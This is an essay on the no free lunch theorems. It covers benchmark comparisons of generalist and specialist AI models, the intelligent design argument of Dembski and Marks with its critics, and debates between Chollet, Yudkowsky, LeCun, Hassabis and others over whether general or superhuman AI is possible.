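The model's predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and found a different one for each sample. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

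The model may have produced a wrong formula because the simulated planets were too light for their masses to affect their orbits, so it could not have inferred those masses. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass and gave the model the correct answer at two points on each orbit. The predictions still implied a wrong formula.

Planets in the simulation did not affect one another, so each followed an ellipse, and the model could predict their positions from the geometry of ellipses without Newton's law.

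Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in models trained on records of the board game Othello. When these models reconstructed the board, they often got it wrong but produced one with the same legal moves as the true board. They had been trained to predict the next move, and many different boards are equivalent for that task.

A model's success across many solar systems or games therefore means that the cases share some structure, but that structure may be shallower than the one a scientist has in mind. These models learned from only one kind of data, so their results may not apply to a generalist trained on physics textbooks.

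### Generalists compared with specialists

Direct comparisons between generalist and specialist models come closer to testing whether a model's breadth worsens its performance. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Intern-S1-Pro Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) compares the model of that name with Biology-Instruction, a specialist language model for biological sequences. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and covers general text, images and several sciences. Both models trained on the same underlying biological data.

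| Task | Intern-S1-Pro | Biology-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 78.14 | 2.57 |
| Enzyme function | 72.70 | 19.79 |
| Protein stability | 60.82 | 60.25 |
| RNA–protein interaction | 58.51 | 74.26 |
| Non-coding RNA family | 34.50 | 63.09 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 52.45 | 39.24 |

The generalist won on 17 of the 21 tasks, but the fluorescence result is not typical. The median difference was 7.3 points in the generalist's favour, and the two largest wins account for almost half of the difference in averages. The specialist's fluorescence score of 2.57 suggests that it hardly learned the task, so the score is a poor guide to what a specialist could achieve.

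The developers had also rewritten Intern-S1-Pro's training text to make it more fluent. They attribute the model's advantage to its larger size and stronger general reasoning, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of either from that of the rewriting.

General models also did better than science models on a test of laboratory science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent correct, and the four science models averaged 25.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9 per cent. One science model scored 29.0 per cent, higher than several general models.

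Intern-S1-Pro, one of the four science models in this comparison, is a generalist compared with a biology model but a specialist compared with Gemini, so its results can be used to support either generalists or specialists. The choice of test also matters. On the benchmark that accompanies the biology model, *Intern-S1-Pro* reports an average of 52.5 for Intern-S1-Pro and 12.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that training on a particular kind of data still helps a great deal.

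The four science models were also a narrow sample, all from the Intern series. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialization from the effects of differences in size, training and settings.

Specialists retain a clearer advantage in some work with tables. *One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three tasks: generating realistic new rows, filling in missing entries and predicting a chosen column. Each comparison set one generalist method against a portfolio of specialists, one for each task. The paper ranked the methods on each task and scored each side by its worst percentile.

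The outcome depended on the measure. **Fidelity** includes how closely generated data match the statistical patterns of the real data. The specialist portfolio beat every generalist on the fidelity measures for numerical data. It also led by 26 to 40 percentile points on the fidelity measures for categories, such as job titles, but only three data sets were available for that comparison.

**Utility** is how useful the generated rows are for prediction, for instance whether a program trained on them works on real ones. Two generalists, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, beat the portfolio on utility by 16 and 14 percentile points. Both were originally built for prediction and can work on a new table without retraining, which may be why their advantage is in utility and not in fidelity.

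The no free lunch theorems do not imply that either a generalist model or a set of specialists should perform better, since a portfolio of specialists also counts as one algorithm. The practical question is whether one network trained on all the tasks uses data and computation more efficiently than several networks trained separately.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A larger general model may outperform a specialized one because of its size rather than its breadth. Extra computation when answering has a similar effect, and Han and colleagues ran several of the general models in modes that allow longer reasoning. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same network size, computation in training and use, and tuning effort.

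Test questions must also be absent from the training data. A model that has memorized the answers to 20 per cent of a test and can work out 30 per cent of the rest scores 44 per cent, although it can answer only 30 per cent of new questions. Generalists train on so much text that such overlap is hard to rule out. Han and colleagues drew their questions partly from published papers and have released 1,049 of the questions, so future models may train on the answers.

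The choice of tasks creates another bias. People build benchmarks for problems they expect to be solvable and for which data exist, not for problems like predicting fair coin tosses, so benchmarks overstate how widely any learner succeeds. Benchmarks can also favour the method their designers had in mind. Wang and colleagues reduced this second problem by choosing most of their 56 data sets with a rule that did not depend on how any method performed.

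A generalist model can be compared with specialists in two ways, depending on how the training budget is divided. Suppose a generalist learns 20 tasks with 20 units of computation. An engineer who cares about only one task should compare the generalist with a specialist that spends all 20 units on that task. Someone who needs all 20 tasks should compare it with 20 specialists that have one unit each. The generalist could do worse than the first specialist and still do better than the 20 with one unit each.

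Wang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of the first kind. They trained five types of model on five data sets, using every combination of the three table tasks. They kept the data and training budget the same within each type, so a model trained on all three tasks received only about a third of its training on each.

Training on a task directly gave the largest gains on that task, but the best results came from models trained on more than one. Models trained on all three tasks (prediction, generation and filling in missing entries) had the best average results for prediction. Models trained on generation and prediction were best at generation, and models trained on filling in entries and prediction were best at filling in entries. Learning a related task apparently helped enough to make up for less practice on the main one.

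The evidence for this benefit is still weak. The benefit varied between types of model, and none of the gains from adding a second task passed Wang and colleagues' full test of robustness. The three tasks also used the same tables, so the benefit may not extend to tasks as different as addition and storytelling.

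## Intelligent design and conservation of information

When one AI model succeeds on many tasks, it is probably because the tasks share some structure. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, argues that in biology such structure must come from a designer. He is a leading advocate of **intelligent design**, the view that natural laws alone cannot produce complex organisms and that an intelligent agent must have played a part. His 2002 book *No Free Lunch* is named after the theorems.

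### Dembski's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution is a search through possible genomes for those that produce complex organisms.
2. Averaged over all fitness functions, no search does better than blind search.
3. Evolution has found complex organisms, which blind search could not have done.
4. Therefore evolution had information about its target, and the only known source of such information is intelligence.

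The statistician Olle Häggström rejects the conclusion but agrees that blind search would fail. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, and there are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to that length. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), he estimates that between one in 10^1,000 and one in 10^1,000,000,000 of these sequences would produce a complex organism.

Dembski accepts that a search can succeed if it suits the fitness function. He argues that this only moves the problem, because the complexity of organisms must then already have been present in the search or the fitness function. He calls this the **displacement problem**.

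### The uniform average in biology

Wolpert reviewed Dembski's book for *Mathematical Reviews*, and a web forum reposted his text as *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002). He called Dembski's arguments "fatally informal and imprecise" because Dembski never properly specifies the quantities that the theorems require, such as the algorithm and the prior. But he wrote that if Dembski had shown that a biological search did better than all but one in 10^50 of the alternatives, there would be a major mystery to explain.

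Wolpert also objected that species change one another's fitness functions, whereas the theorems assume a fixed one. This objection is weaker because he and Macready later concluded that their original theorem roughly covers natural coevolution.

Dembski told his critics that displacement was his key point and that the theorems were only one instance of it. He said he had never intended a strict mathematical proof, and compared his claim to the conservation of energy, which physicists do not prove mathematically either. Another defender, Eric Holloway, argued that critics who stress the complications of real evolution have accepted that the theorem applies to simple models. *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011), a post on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, disputes this.

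Häggström's objection applies even to the simplest model, one species in a fixed environment. Under the uniform average, the fitness values of different genomes are independent, so changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. Children are usually born with dozens of new mutations, so on that assumption none of us would be alive.

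In reality, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls **clustering**. This clustering helps natural selection for the same reason that smooth scores helped the hill climber.

In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, the preprint of the later article, Häggström (2005) argues that nobody has reason to expect natural laws to produce a uniform distribution, and so rejects a reply Dembski could make, that clustering is itself evidence of a designer. Similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature. For example, most single-letter mutations in humans have no noticeable effect on fitness, which biologists explain by noting that most human DNA does not code for anything.

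This is enough to make the theorem irrelevant to evolution. It does not prove that natural selection can produce every complex organ, and Häggström accepts that clustering alone does not guarantee success. But anyone who claims that selection cannot has to study realistic fitness functions.

### Specified complexity

Dembski uses **specified complexity** as the sign that evolution has found something chance could not. An event has this property if it matches an independently given pattern and is very improbable under every relevant natural explanation. Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, point out that "complex" here means only "improbable". They find that in practice Dembski usually rules out just one explanation, a random draw from a uniform distribution.

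One of William Dembski's examples is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who had to assign the order of parties on ballots fairly. Caputo, a Democrat, put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. With a fair coin, the probability of at least 40 is 42/2^41, or about one in 52 billion. This is a good reason to reject the fair coin, but it doesn't establish design, since Caputo might have used a biased coin by mistake. Similarly, a calculation that rules out the random assembly of a genome does not rule out natural selection.

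The method can also fail when nobody has thought of the right explanation yet. In 1967, the astronomer Jocelyn Bell detected regular radio pulses from space, including about 1,340 in one half-hour. The pulses were improbable and matched a simple pattern, so Elsberry and Shallit presume that Dembski's method would have attributed them to an intelligent source. They came from a spinning neutron star. Bell's team had considered intelligent senders alongside other explanations, but rejected that idea after finding similar signals from other directions. Elsberry and Shallit conclude that investigators should always compare design with other explanations, as Bell's team did.

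### Whether evolution has a target

Specified complexity also presupposes a target, and many critics deny that evolution has one. Felsenstein and English (2015) argue in *Fitness surfaces and searches* that a species can flourish without ever reaching the fittest possible genome, because its survival depends on its fitness along the way.

Dembski can answer that the target is the set of all complex organisms rather than a single best one. This meets the objection in principle, but the calculation then depends on the size of that set, which nobody knows how to measure. Häggström's two estimates of the set's share of the search space differ by a factor with almost a billion digits.

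### Active information

Dembski later developed the argument with Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University. In a 2009 article, "Conservation of Information in Search", they measured how much help a search receives. Let p be the probability that blind search finds the target and q the probability that some other search does.

- **Endogenous information** is −log₂ p, the difficulty of the problem for blind search.
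- **Exogenous information** is −log₂ q, the difficulty that remains for the other search.
- **Active information** is the difference between them, log₂(q/p).

Their best-known example is a program from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It starts with a random string of 28 characters, makes copies with random changes, and keeps the copy closest to METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each character is one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings, and the endogenous information is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits.

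One version of the program needs about 728 tries, according to The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009). If q is one success per 728 tries, the exogenous information is about 9.5 bits and the active information is about 124 bits.

A search can gain active information just by making more guesses. Making 1,000 random guesses instead of one adds about ten bits, although the searcher knows nothing more about the target. A fair comparison therefore gives both searches the same number of guesses.

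A comment on the blog post *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers* (2009) objects that Dembski and Marks analysed a "partitioned search", which never changes a letter once it is correct, instead of Dawkins's program. The mistake hardly affects the result, because a partitioned search that redraws all the wrong letters each time needs about 105 tries, which gives 126 bits.

Dembski and Marks are right that the programmer supplied the target, since both programs score a string by its distance from the phrase. Dawkins used the program to show how much faster cumulative selection is than chance, and he warned that real evolution has no long-term goal. In *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, Dembski (2009) cited the critique of this program as a reason to count the article as support for intelligent design, but a flaw in one illustration is not evidence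 that natural selection needs a programmer.

The Panda's Thumb post offers a different interpretation of the article, in which the information is in the fitness surface (how fitness changes between neighbouring genomes) and natural selection transfers it into the genomes. If this interpretation is right, active information is compatible with evolution.

### The search for a search

If a good search needs information, one can ask how hard it is to find a good search. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, treat the choice of a search as a search in its own right. They later extended the theory with Winston Ewert. In the version that Felsenstein and English summarize, a search is any probability distribution over possible results. If all such distributions are equally likely, at most a fraction

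p/q

of them find the target with probability q or higher.

In the proof, the uniform choice favours no point over another, so the average probability of success over all searches is p. If a fraction r of the searches succeed with probability at least q, the average is at least rq, so r is at most p/q.

In the weasel example, 728 blind guesses succeed with a probability of about 6 × 10^−38, so at most one search in 1.6 × 10^37 is certain to succeed with that many guesses. Picking such a search at random is at least as improbable as finding the phrase with 728 blind guesses. Expressed in bits, the improbability of finding the phrase this way equals the active information, about 124. Dembski and Marks conclude that finding a good search is at least as hard as the original problem.

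Dembski and Marks also wrote in the 2010 article that if nothing is known about the target, any search other than a uniform one has negative active information on average and so performs worse than random search. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) criticizes this claim, pointing out that no free lunch would lead one to expect equal performance.

A small example shows what went wrong. Suppose the target is equally likely to be at either of two points, and a search picks the first with a probability of 3/4. Its average probability of success is 1/2, the same as for a blind guess. Its active information is 0.58 bits if the target is at the first point and −1 bit if it is at the second, an average of −0.21. This average is negative only because of the logarithm. The same critic also noticed that the proof did not cover overlapping targets. Ewert agreed, and an alternative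 proof for the uniform case was added to the paper's online version.

### Why fitness surfaces are smooth

Felsenstein and English ask what a uniform choice among searches would correspond to in biology, without disputing the details of the mathematics. Most of these "searches" ignore fitness or move towards less fit genomes. A process in which fitter organisms leave more offspring is already a rare exception among them, whether or not anybody designed it.

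Their model is an organism with 1,000 DNA bases. Each base can change to any of three others, so every genome has 3,000 neighbours. The organism starts with a random genome and moves to its fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than the current genome. The target is the single fittest genome. After one move, the organism is about 3,001 times as likely as a blind guess to have reached the target, whatever the fitness function.

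This advantage amounts to only 11.6 bits, while finding one genome among 4^1,000 requires 2,000 bits. On a surface with no pattern, the organism soon gets stuck on a local peak. In English's simulations, these peaks were typically higher than 99.98 per cent of all points, but an organism on such a peak may still not survive if far fewer than 0.02 per cent of genomes are viable.

Most of the active information must therefore come from smoothness. On the smoothest possible surface, where every move corrects one base, the organism reaches the target from any starting point within 1,000 moves.

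Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness of fitness landscapes to ordinary physics, in which long-range interactions are weak. The effects of separate mutations therefore often combine predictably, so two harmful changes are usually worse than one. Lin and colleagues make a similar argument from locality. Felsenstein and English leave the question of whether somebody chose the laws of physics to cosmologists.

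Their reply explains why real fitness surfaces are smoother than random ones, but it does not establish whether those surfaces are smooth enough for any particular organ to evolve. Biologists would have to investigate that, since it cannot be settled with the p/q theorem.

The theorem also does not show where active information comes from. Suppose rain falls evenly on a square kilometre of land and all of it drains through one square metre. A square metre chosen at random has a one in a million chance of being the outlet, so the drainage has about 20 bits of active information, which come from gravity and the slope of the land. Inferring a designer from the rarity of good searches also requires assuming that, without a designer, nature's search would have been drawn uniformly at random, and nothing in the mathematics supports this assumption.

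### Few problems greatly favour one algorithm

A related theorem keeps the algorithm fixed and varies the problem. In *The Famine of Forte* (2016), Montañez defines a problem as a search space, a target and a binary string containing whatever information the algorithm receives. If the target is a fraction p of the space, an algorithm's average probability of success per evaluation reaches q on at most a fraction p/q of all problems. For example, if the target is ten of a million candidates, an algorithm can average a 10 per cent chance of success per evaluation on at most one problem in 10,000.

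The bound follows from the earlier averaging argument. The count includes every pairing of a string with a target, so in most of these problems the string is unrelated to the target.

Montañez concludes that finding problems on which an algorithm excels takes insight or extra information, such as knowledge that the function is smooth. This is sound advice for an engineer, but it does not support intelligent design, because physical laws can make problems with smooth functions common in the world even though they are rare among all possible problems.

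### The defenders' current position

Dembski still defends the argument, now calling it the "law of conservation of information". *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast ID The Future, describes it as the principle that a search redistributes information from earlier sources instead of creating it from nothing. Dembski and his host propose using the law to judge which theory of life's origins fits best. *Immaterial Evidence*, a sympathetic article in the magazine Salvo, credits the underlying idea to the biologist Peter Medawar and to English's 1996 paper. English has since withdrawn that paper's account of conservation.

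The claim that evolution redistributes information is compatible with natural selection, which could transfer information from the environment to genomes. Defenders of intelligent design then ask where the environment's information came from. It is reasonable to ask why physical laws produce smooth fitness surfaces, but calling this improbable requires a probability distribution over possible laws. A uniform distribution over laws is no better justified than one over fitness functions.

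Häggström points out in a preprint that intelligent design only moves the problem of complexity back a step, since one can ask who designed the designer. A designer ends the regress only if defenders of intelligent design exempt intelligence from the rule they apply to nature.

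## Arguments from no free lunch about powerful AI

Defenders of intelligent design use the no free lunch theorems to argue that natural selection cannot explain complex organisms. Some AI researchers use the same theorems to argue that no machine could become vastly more capable in general than people. They often use this argument against the idea of an **intelligence explosion**, a hypothetical process in which each AI designs a better one until machines far surpass humans.

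### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. The part that relies on no free lunch has this structure:

1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems.
2. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, so it can only be understood in relation to a specific problem.
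3. Therefore there is no general intelligence. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus, a human in being human, and an AI in a narrow task.
4. A specialised intelligence depends on its body, upbringing and environment, so improving its brain alone cannot make it grow without limit.
5. Therefore an AI that redesigned itself would not set off runaway growth.

"General" means different things in the first and third premises. The theorem rules out an algorithm that beats chance when every possible problem counts equally. People who worry about an intelligence explosion have in mind a machine that does well on the far smaller range of real-world problems. The fourth premise is a claim about brains and cultures, and the theorem does not support it.

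In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the no free lunch theorem trivial and thought it a poor basis for claims about the limits of AI. He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, disputed Chollet's separate claim that scientific progress is linear, but did not discuss the theorem. Barak agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains an individual's influence. But he argued that progress has accelerated because scientists use its results to make more progress, as when quantum physics helps engineers build better computers.

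Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied to the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Unlike Barak, he broadly accepted that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he attributed this to human bureaucracies, which a single AI would not need. The no free lunch theorems do not help to settle this disagreement about growth rates.

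### A ladder of coin predictors

Yudkowsky's main reply is that one predictor can be more general than another even though none is better on all sequences. He ranks four predictors of coin tosses.

The narrowest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias but cannot adapt to a coin with any other.

**Laplace's rule of succession** learns the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

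(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule starts at 1/2, and after four heads in a row it gives tails a probability of 1/6. If the coin's true bias is 0.73, the rule's estimate gets close to that after a couple of hundred tosses.

A human is the next step up, because people also notice patterns in the order of the tosses. In the sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the tosses are heads, while a person soon predicts each toss with near certainty. Solomonoff induction is at the top. It can learn any pattern that a short program generates, but no computer can carry it out.

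Log loss shows what each step is worth. The table gives the expected loss in bits over 1,000 tosses.

| Sequence | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with 73% heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| Coin with 7% heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 371 |
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,004 |
| HTT repeated | 1,000 | 1,410 | 924 |

Laplace's rule does almost as well as the specialist on the specialist's own coin and far better on the others. If a 50-bit program prints HTT forever, Solomonoff induction loses at most 50 bits on that sequence.

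A fair coin makes every sequence of 1,000 tosses equally likely, so it corresponds to the uniform average. On that average, Laplace's rule is four bits worse than always saying 0.5. It is never more than five bits worse on any sequence, and it is 990 bits better on 1,000 heads in a row. If the score is instead the number of wrong guesses, every predictor averages 500 on a fair coin, as the theorem requires. A general predictor therefore loses very little on patternless sequences and can gain a great deal on the rest.

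The ranking is informal, as Yudkowsky says. A person would probably do worse than Laplace's rule on an ordinary biased coin, because people are bad at keeping exact counts. "More general" here means doing well in more of the environments that are likely to occur in the real world. That is a judgement about the world, not a theorem.

### Whether the argument rules out humans

Yudkowsky also objects that Chollet's argument would prove too much. Humans cannot beat chance on all possible problems either, yet they have walked on the Moon and chimpanzees have not. If the theorem permits that gap in ability, it also permits a similar gap between humans and machines.

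Chollet could reply that he never denied human achievements, only their generality. But if a "specialised" intelligence can build rockets, then calling a future AI specialised doesn't put a useful limit on what it can do, and his conclusion needs such a limit.

Yudkowsky adds that humans succeeded on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth, such as the charge of an electron. In a universe where past observations could not be used to predict future ones, humans and machines would all fail.

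Yudkowsky accepts that any general learner needs some experience before it can handle a specific problem, but it does not follow that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed all human players after three days of self-play, and he sees no strong reason why an AI could not surpass human methods of reasoning or scientific research in the same way. The step from Go to reasoning and research is much weaker. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, but nobody has a simulator that accurate for an unknown disease or a new material.

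### Narrow AI in 2017 and 2026

Chollet supported his third premise by observing that the AIs of 2017 were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" such as playing Go or sorting images into known categories. This description was fair at the time but no longer is. A single model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about laboratory data, and general models have beaten specialised ones on some scientific tests.

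Chollet has changed his assessment of current systems. In 2019 he introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as a basic test of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a 2025 comment quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that failing the test indicates almost no ability to adapt, and passing it indicates some.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said he would probably have called today's models AGI (artificial general intelligence) if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs (*Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, The Decoder, May 2026). Vinyals was describing particular systems, and later ones may not have these gaps, whereas Chollet's theorem would apply to all systems equally.

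### LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a renewed dispute over general intelligence between two prominent AI researchers in December 2025. LeCun, who was leaving his post at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which humans play badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

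Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under no free lunch, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. In theory, such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it more remarkable that humans invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

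The two mostly agreed about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis called those systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI at Davos a month later.

Hassabis's distinction is useful, but his appeal to Turing machines is too strong. A machine that can run any program cannot necessarily find the right one from examples. No computable learner can learn every computable sequence, which is why no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. His position requires only that a brain or a model can learn a very wide range of the things people care about.

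In the weaker of two arguments on LeCun's side, he and his co-authors later replied that humans, with finite time and memory, can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. The same is true of every physical machine, because almost every function is patternless and its full table of values is too large to store. The fraction therefore does not show that humans are more specialised than a machine has to be.

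Chess is better evidence because it is a structured problem that machines solve much better than people do. In a February 2026 Hindustan Times article, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun added route planning and equation solving as examples, and said that people see themselves as general because they can only imagine problems they understand.

These examples suggest that human ability is far from the limit of what is possible, so they don't support the idea that no free lunch will keep machines weak. LeCun does not use them to argue for that idea, and a forum discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him as expecting machines to surpass humans eventually "in all domains where humans are intelligent".

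### The case for specialization

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, published a fuller form of LeCun's argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that researchers should stop aiming at AGI, partly because a system able to do anything computable is not feasible. They give two reasons why it is not feasible, but present them as one reason in different words.

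Goldfeder and colleagues take the no free lunch theorem to mean that no single algorithm works best for every problem. This is true, but it is weaker than the theorem and can be proved without it. If two problems have their optima at different points, no algorithm can be best on both, because the best algorithm for each tries that problem's optimum first. One algorithm can still be very good at both. The theorem's uniform average over problems also does not apply to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues criticize, because that definition gives simpler environments more weight.

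Their other reason is that resources are finite. If a system divides energy E equally among N tasks, each task gets E/N, which approaches zero as N grows. A system that concentrates on a few tasks will therefore do better on them. This argument has nothing to do with the theorem, which would hold even for a machine with unlimited energy and computing time.

The resource argument assumes that every task needs its own share of resources. But a child can learn long multiplication in a finite number of lessons, and that one method solves infinitely many problems. A system can also wait until a task comes up before learning it, and it will only meet finitely many tasks.

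For a fixed budget and a finite list of tasks, specialists do have an advantage, but it can be small. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, accepts that a specialised algorithm can probably do better with equal resources, but notes that any improvement, however small, counts as "better". Suppose that the error rate on a task is 1 divided by the square root of the units of computation spent on it. A specialist that spends a million units on one task has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. A generalist that splits the million units equally among 100 unrelated tasks has an error rate of 1 per cent on each. That is ten times the specialist's error rate, but the generalist is still right 99 per cent of the time on all 100 tasks. With 100 times the budget, it would match a specialist on every task.

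Goldfeder and colleagues also offer practical evidence. Training a model on several tasks can cause **negative transfer**, where learning one task makes the model worse at another because the two compete for the same parameters. AlphaFold succeeded by focusing on one scientific problem, predicting the shapes of proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that had to fold laundry as well as predict protein shapes would be worse at proteins than a specialist model, unless it contained specialised parts of its own.

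That exception greatly weakens the argument. Some large models already send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, and users still treat each as a single model. Calling such a system one generalist or many specialists doesn't change what it can do. Negative transfer is a real problem, but researchers have to measure it experimentally for each group of tasks, and training on related tasks sometimes helps.

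Their replacement for AGI is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast it learns. This goal is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI, and close to what Hassabis means by "general". They expect the objection that they are only changing the terminology, and answer that using the wrong word leads researchers to imitate humans. That may be a good reason to change the word, but it does not imply any limit on how powerful AI could become.

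### Whether the theorems matter for AI at all

Yudkowsky had already made the opposite case in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, published on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. He argued that such theorems concern all possible universes, while ours is a special case with far more order than a random one. For example, finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is roughly NP-hard in theory, but organisms survive with proteins that fold reliably, whether or not they reach that shape.

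Arbital accepts impossibility results whose assumptions hold in the real world. For example, it treats the second law of thermodynamics as a kind of no free lunch theorem that applies in our universe and forbids perpetual motion.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. He compares the theorem to a game of guessing the rolls of a die. He argues that inventing technology or carrying out a plan is nothing like this game, so the theorem has "basically nothing to do with AGI".

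Byrnes then imagines an AI that does the work of the whole world's research system, but with every researcher thinking 1,000 times faster and able to make copies of themselves. The theorem does not rule this out. Human researchers already exist, so their results are compatible with the theorem. Thinking faster does not change that, because the theorem counts only evaluations, not the time between them.

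This is right about most of what people want AI to do, but "basically nothing" is too strong, because people sometimes create a uniform distribution on purpose. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentions conflict with an equal or stronger opponent. In a game where one player hides a coin and the other guesses heads or tails, a player who decides by tossing the coin cannot be predicted more than half the time on average. Encryption works similarly, since finding a random key is a needle-in-a-haystack search. Intelligence does not reduce the number of keys to test, although an intelligent attacker would try to steal the key instead.

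### Whether a stronger limit might exist

Generality could still be limited even if these theorems do not show it. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, called the no free lunch theorems uninteresting here because an AI needs to do well only in most environments, not all. He presumably meant most realistic environments, since almost all possible environments are patternless and an AI could not do well in most of them if each counted equally. He then asked whether there might be "a more general restrictive theorem" that would make a generalist pitifully weak compared with a specialist.

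He illustrated the idea with three skills (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and defined an AI's power as the product of the scores. Suppose the AIs in the first three rows below are equally hard to build.

| AI | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
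| Two specialists, poorly combined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| Two specialists, perfectly combined | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

Multiplying the scores favours balanced skills, but balance takes so many resources that the specialist is still the most powerful of the first three. The last two rows show that the result depends on how well specialists work together. Armstrong supposed that combining a social specialist with a spatial one might give scores of only 21, 21 and 5, making the combination less powerful than either alone. If both kept their full abilities, the combination would be 20 times as powerful as one specialist.

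Armstrong invented these numbers to show what a limit could look like, and he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. He listed reasons to doubt such a limit, including that specialists could be networked together or that an AI could write specialised programs as needed. A commenter noted that people have become chemists and programmers even though evolution never produced a species for either job, which suggests that a general mind that specialises later is an effective design.

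The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the bolder claim, in *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (first published in 2017), that no mind could be the best at everything and no organism could be the fittest in every environment. He based this on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", under which adapting a brain or a network to some problems always handicaps it on others. He did not rely on the theorem itself, because it ignores how likely each problem is.

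One of his readers replied that trade-offs of this kind apply only to designs already at the limit of what is possible. A design below that limit can improve in every respect at once. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and may themselves be far below the limit. Similarly, the speed of light limits every vehicle, but engineers can still build one that is much faster than a runner.

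Hoel's evidence in 2017 included game-playing programs, none of which did well across a range of computer games. In a later note, he accepted that single agents now do well on several tasks and said he expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though not a superintelligence with almost magical powers. Even if such a trade-off were established, it would not make AI safe. Armstrong concluded that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

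### Limits on any optimizer

Some limits apply to an optimizer however powerful it becomes:

- **Evaluations.** If an optimizer can learn about a problem only by testing candidates, it needs at least as many tests as the black-box complexity of the class it has to be ready for.
- **Computation.** Some tasks are long whatever method one uses. Moving 64 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585 years at a billion moves per second. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning problems in general quickly become intractable in the worst case.
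- **Information.** A test with two possible results provides at most one bit. If any of a million compounds is equally likely to be the one that works, no strategy can guarantee finding it in fewer than 20 such tests.

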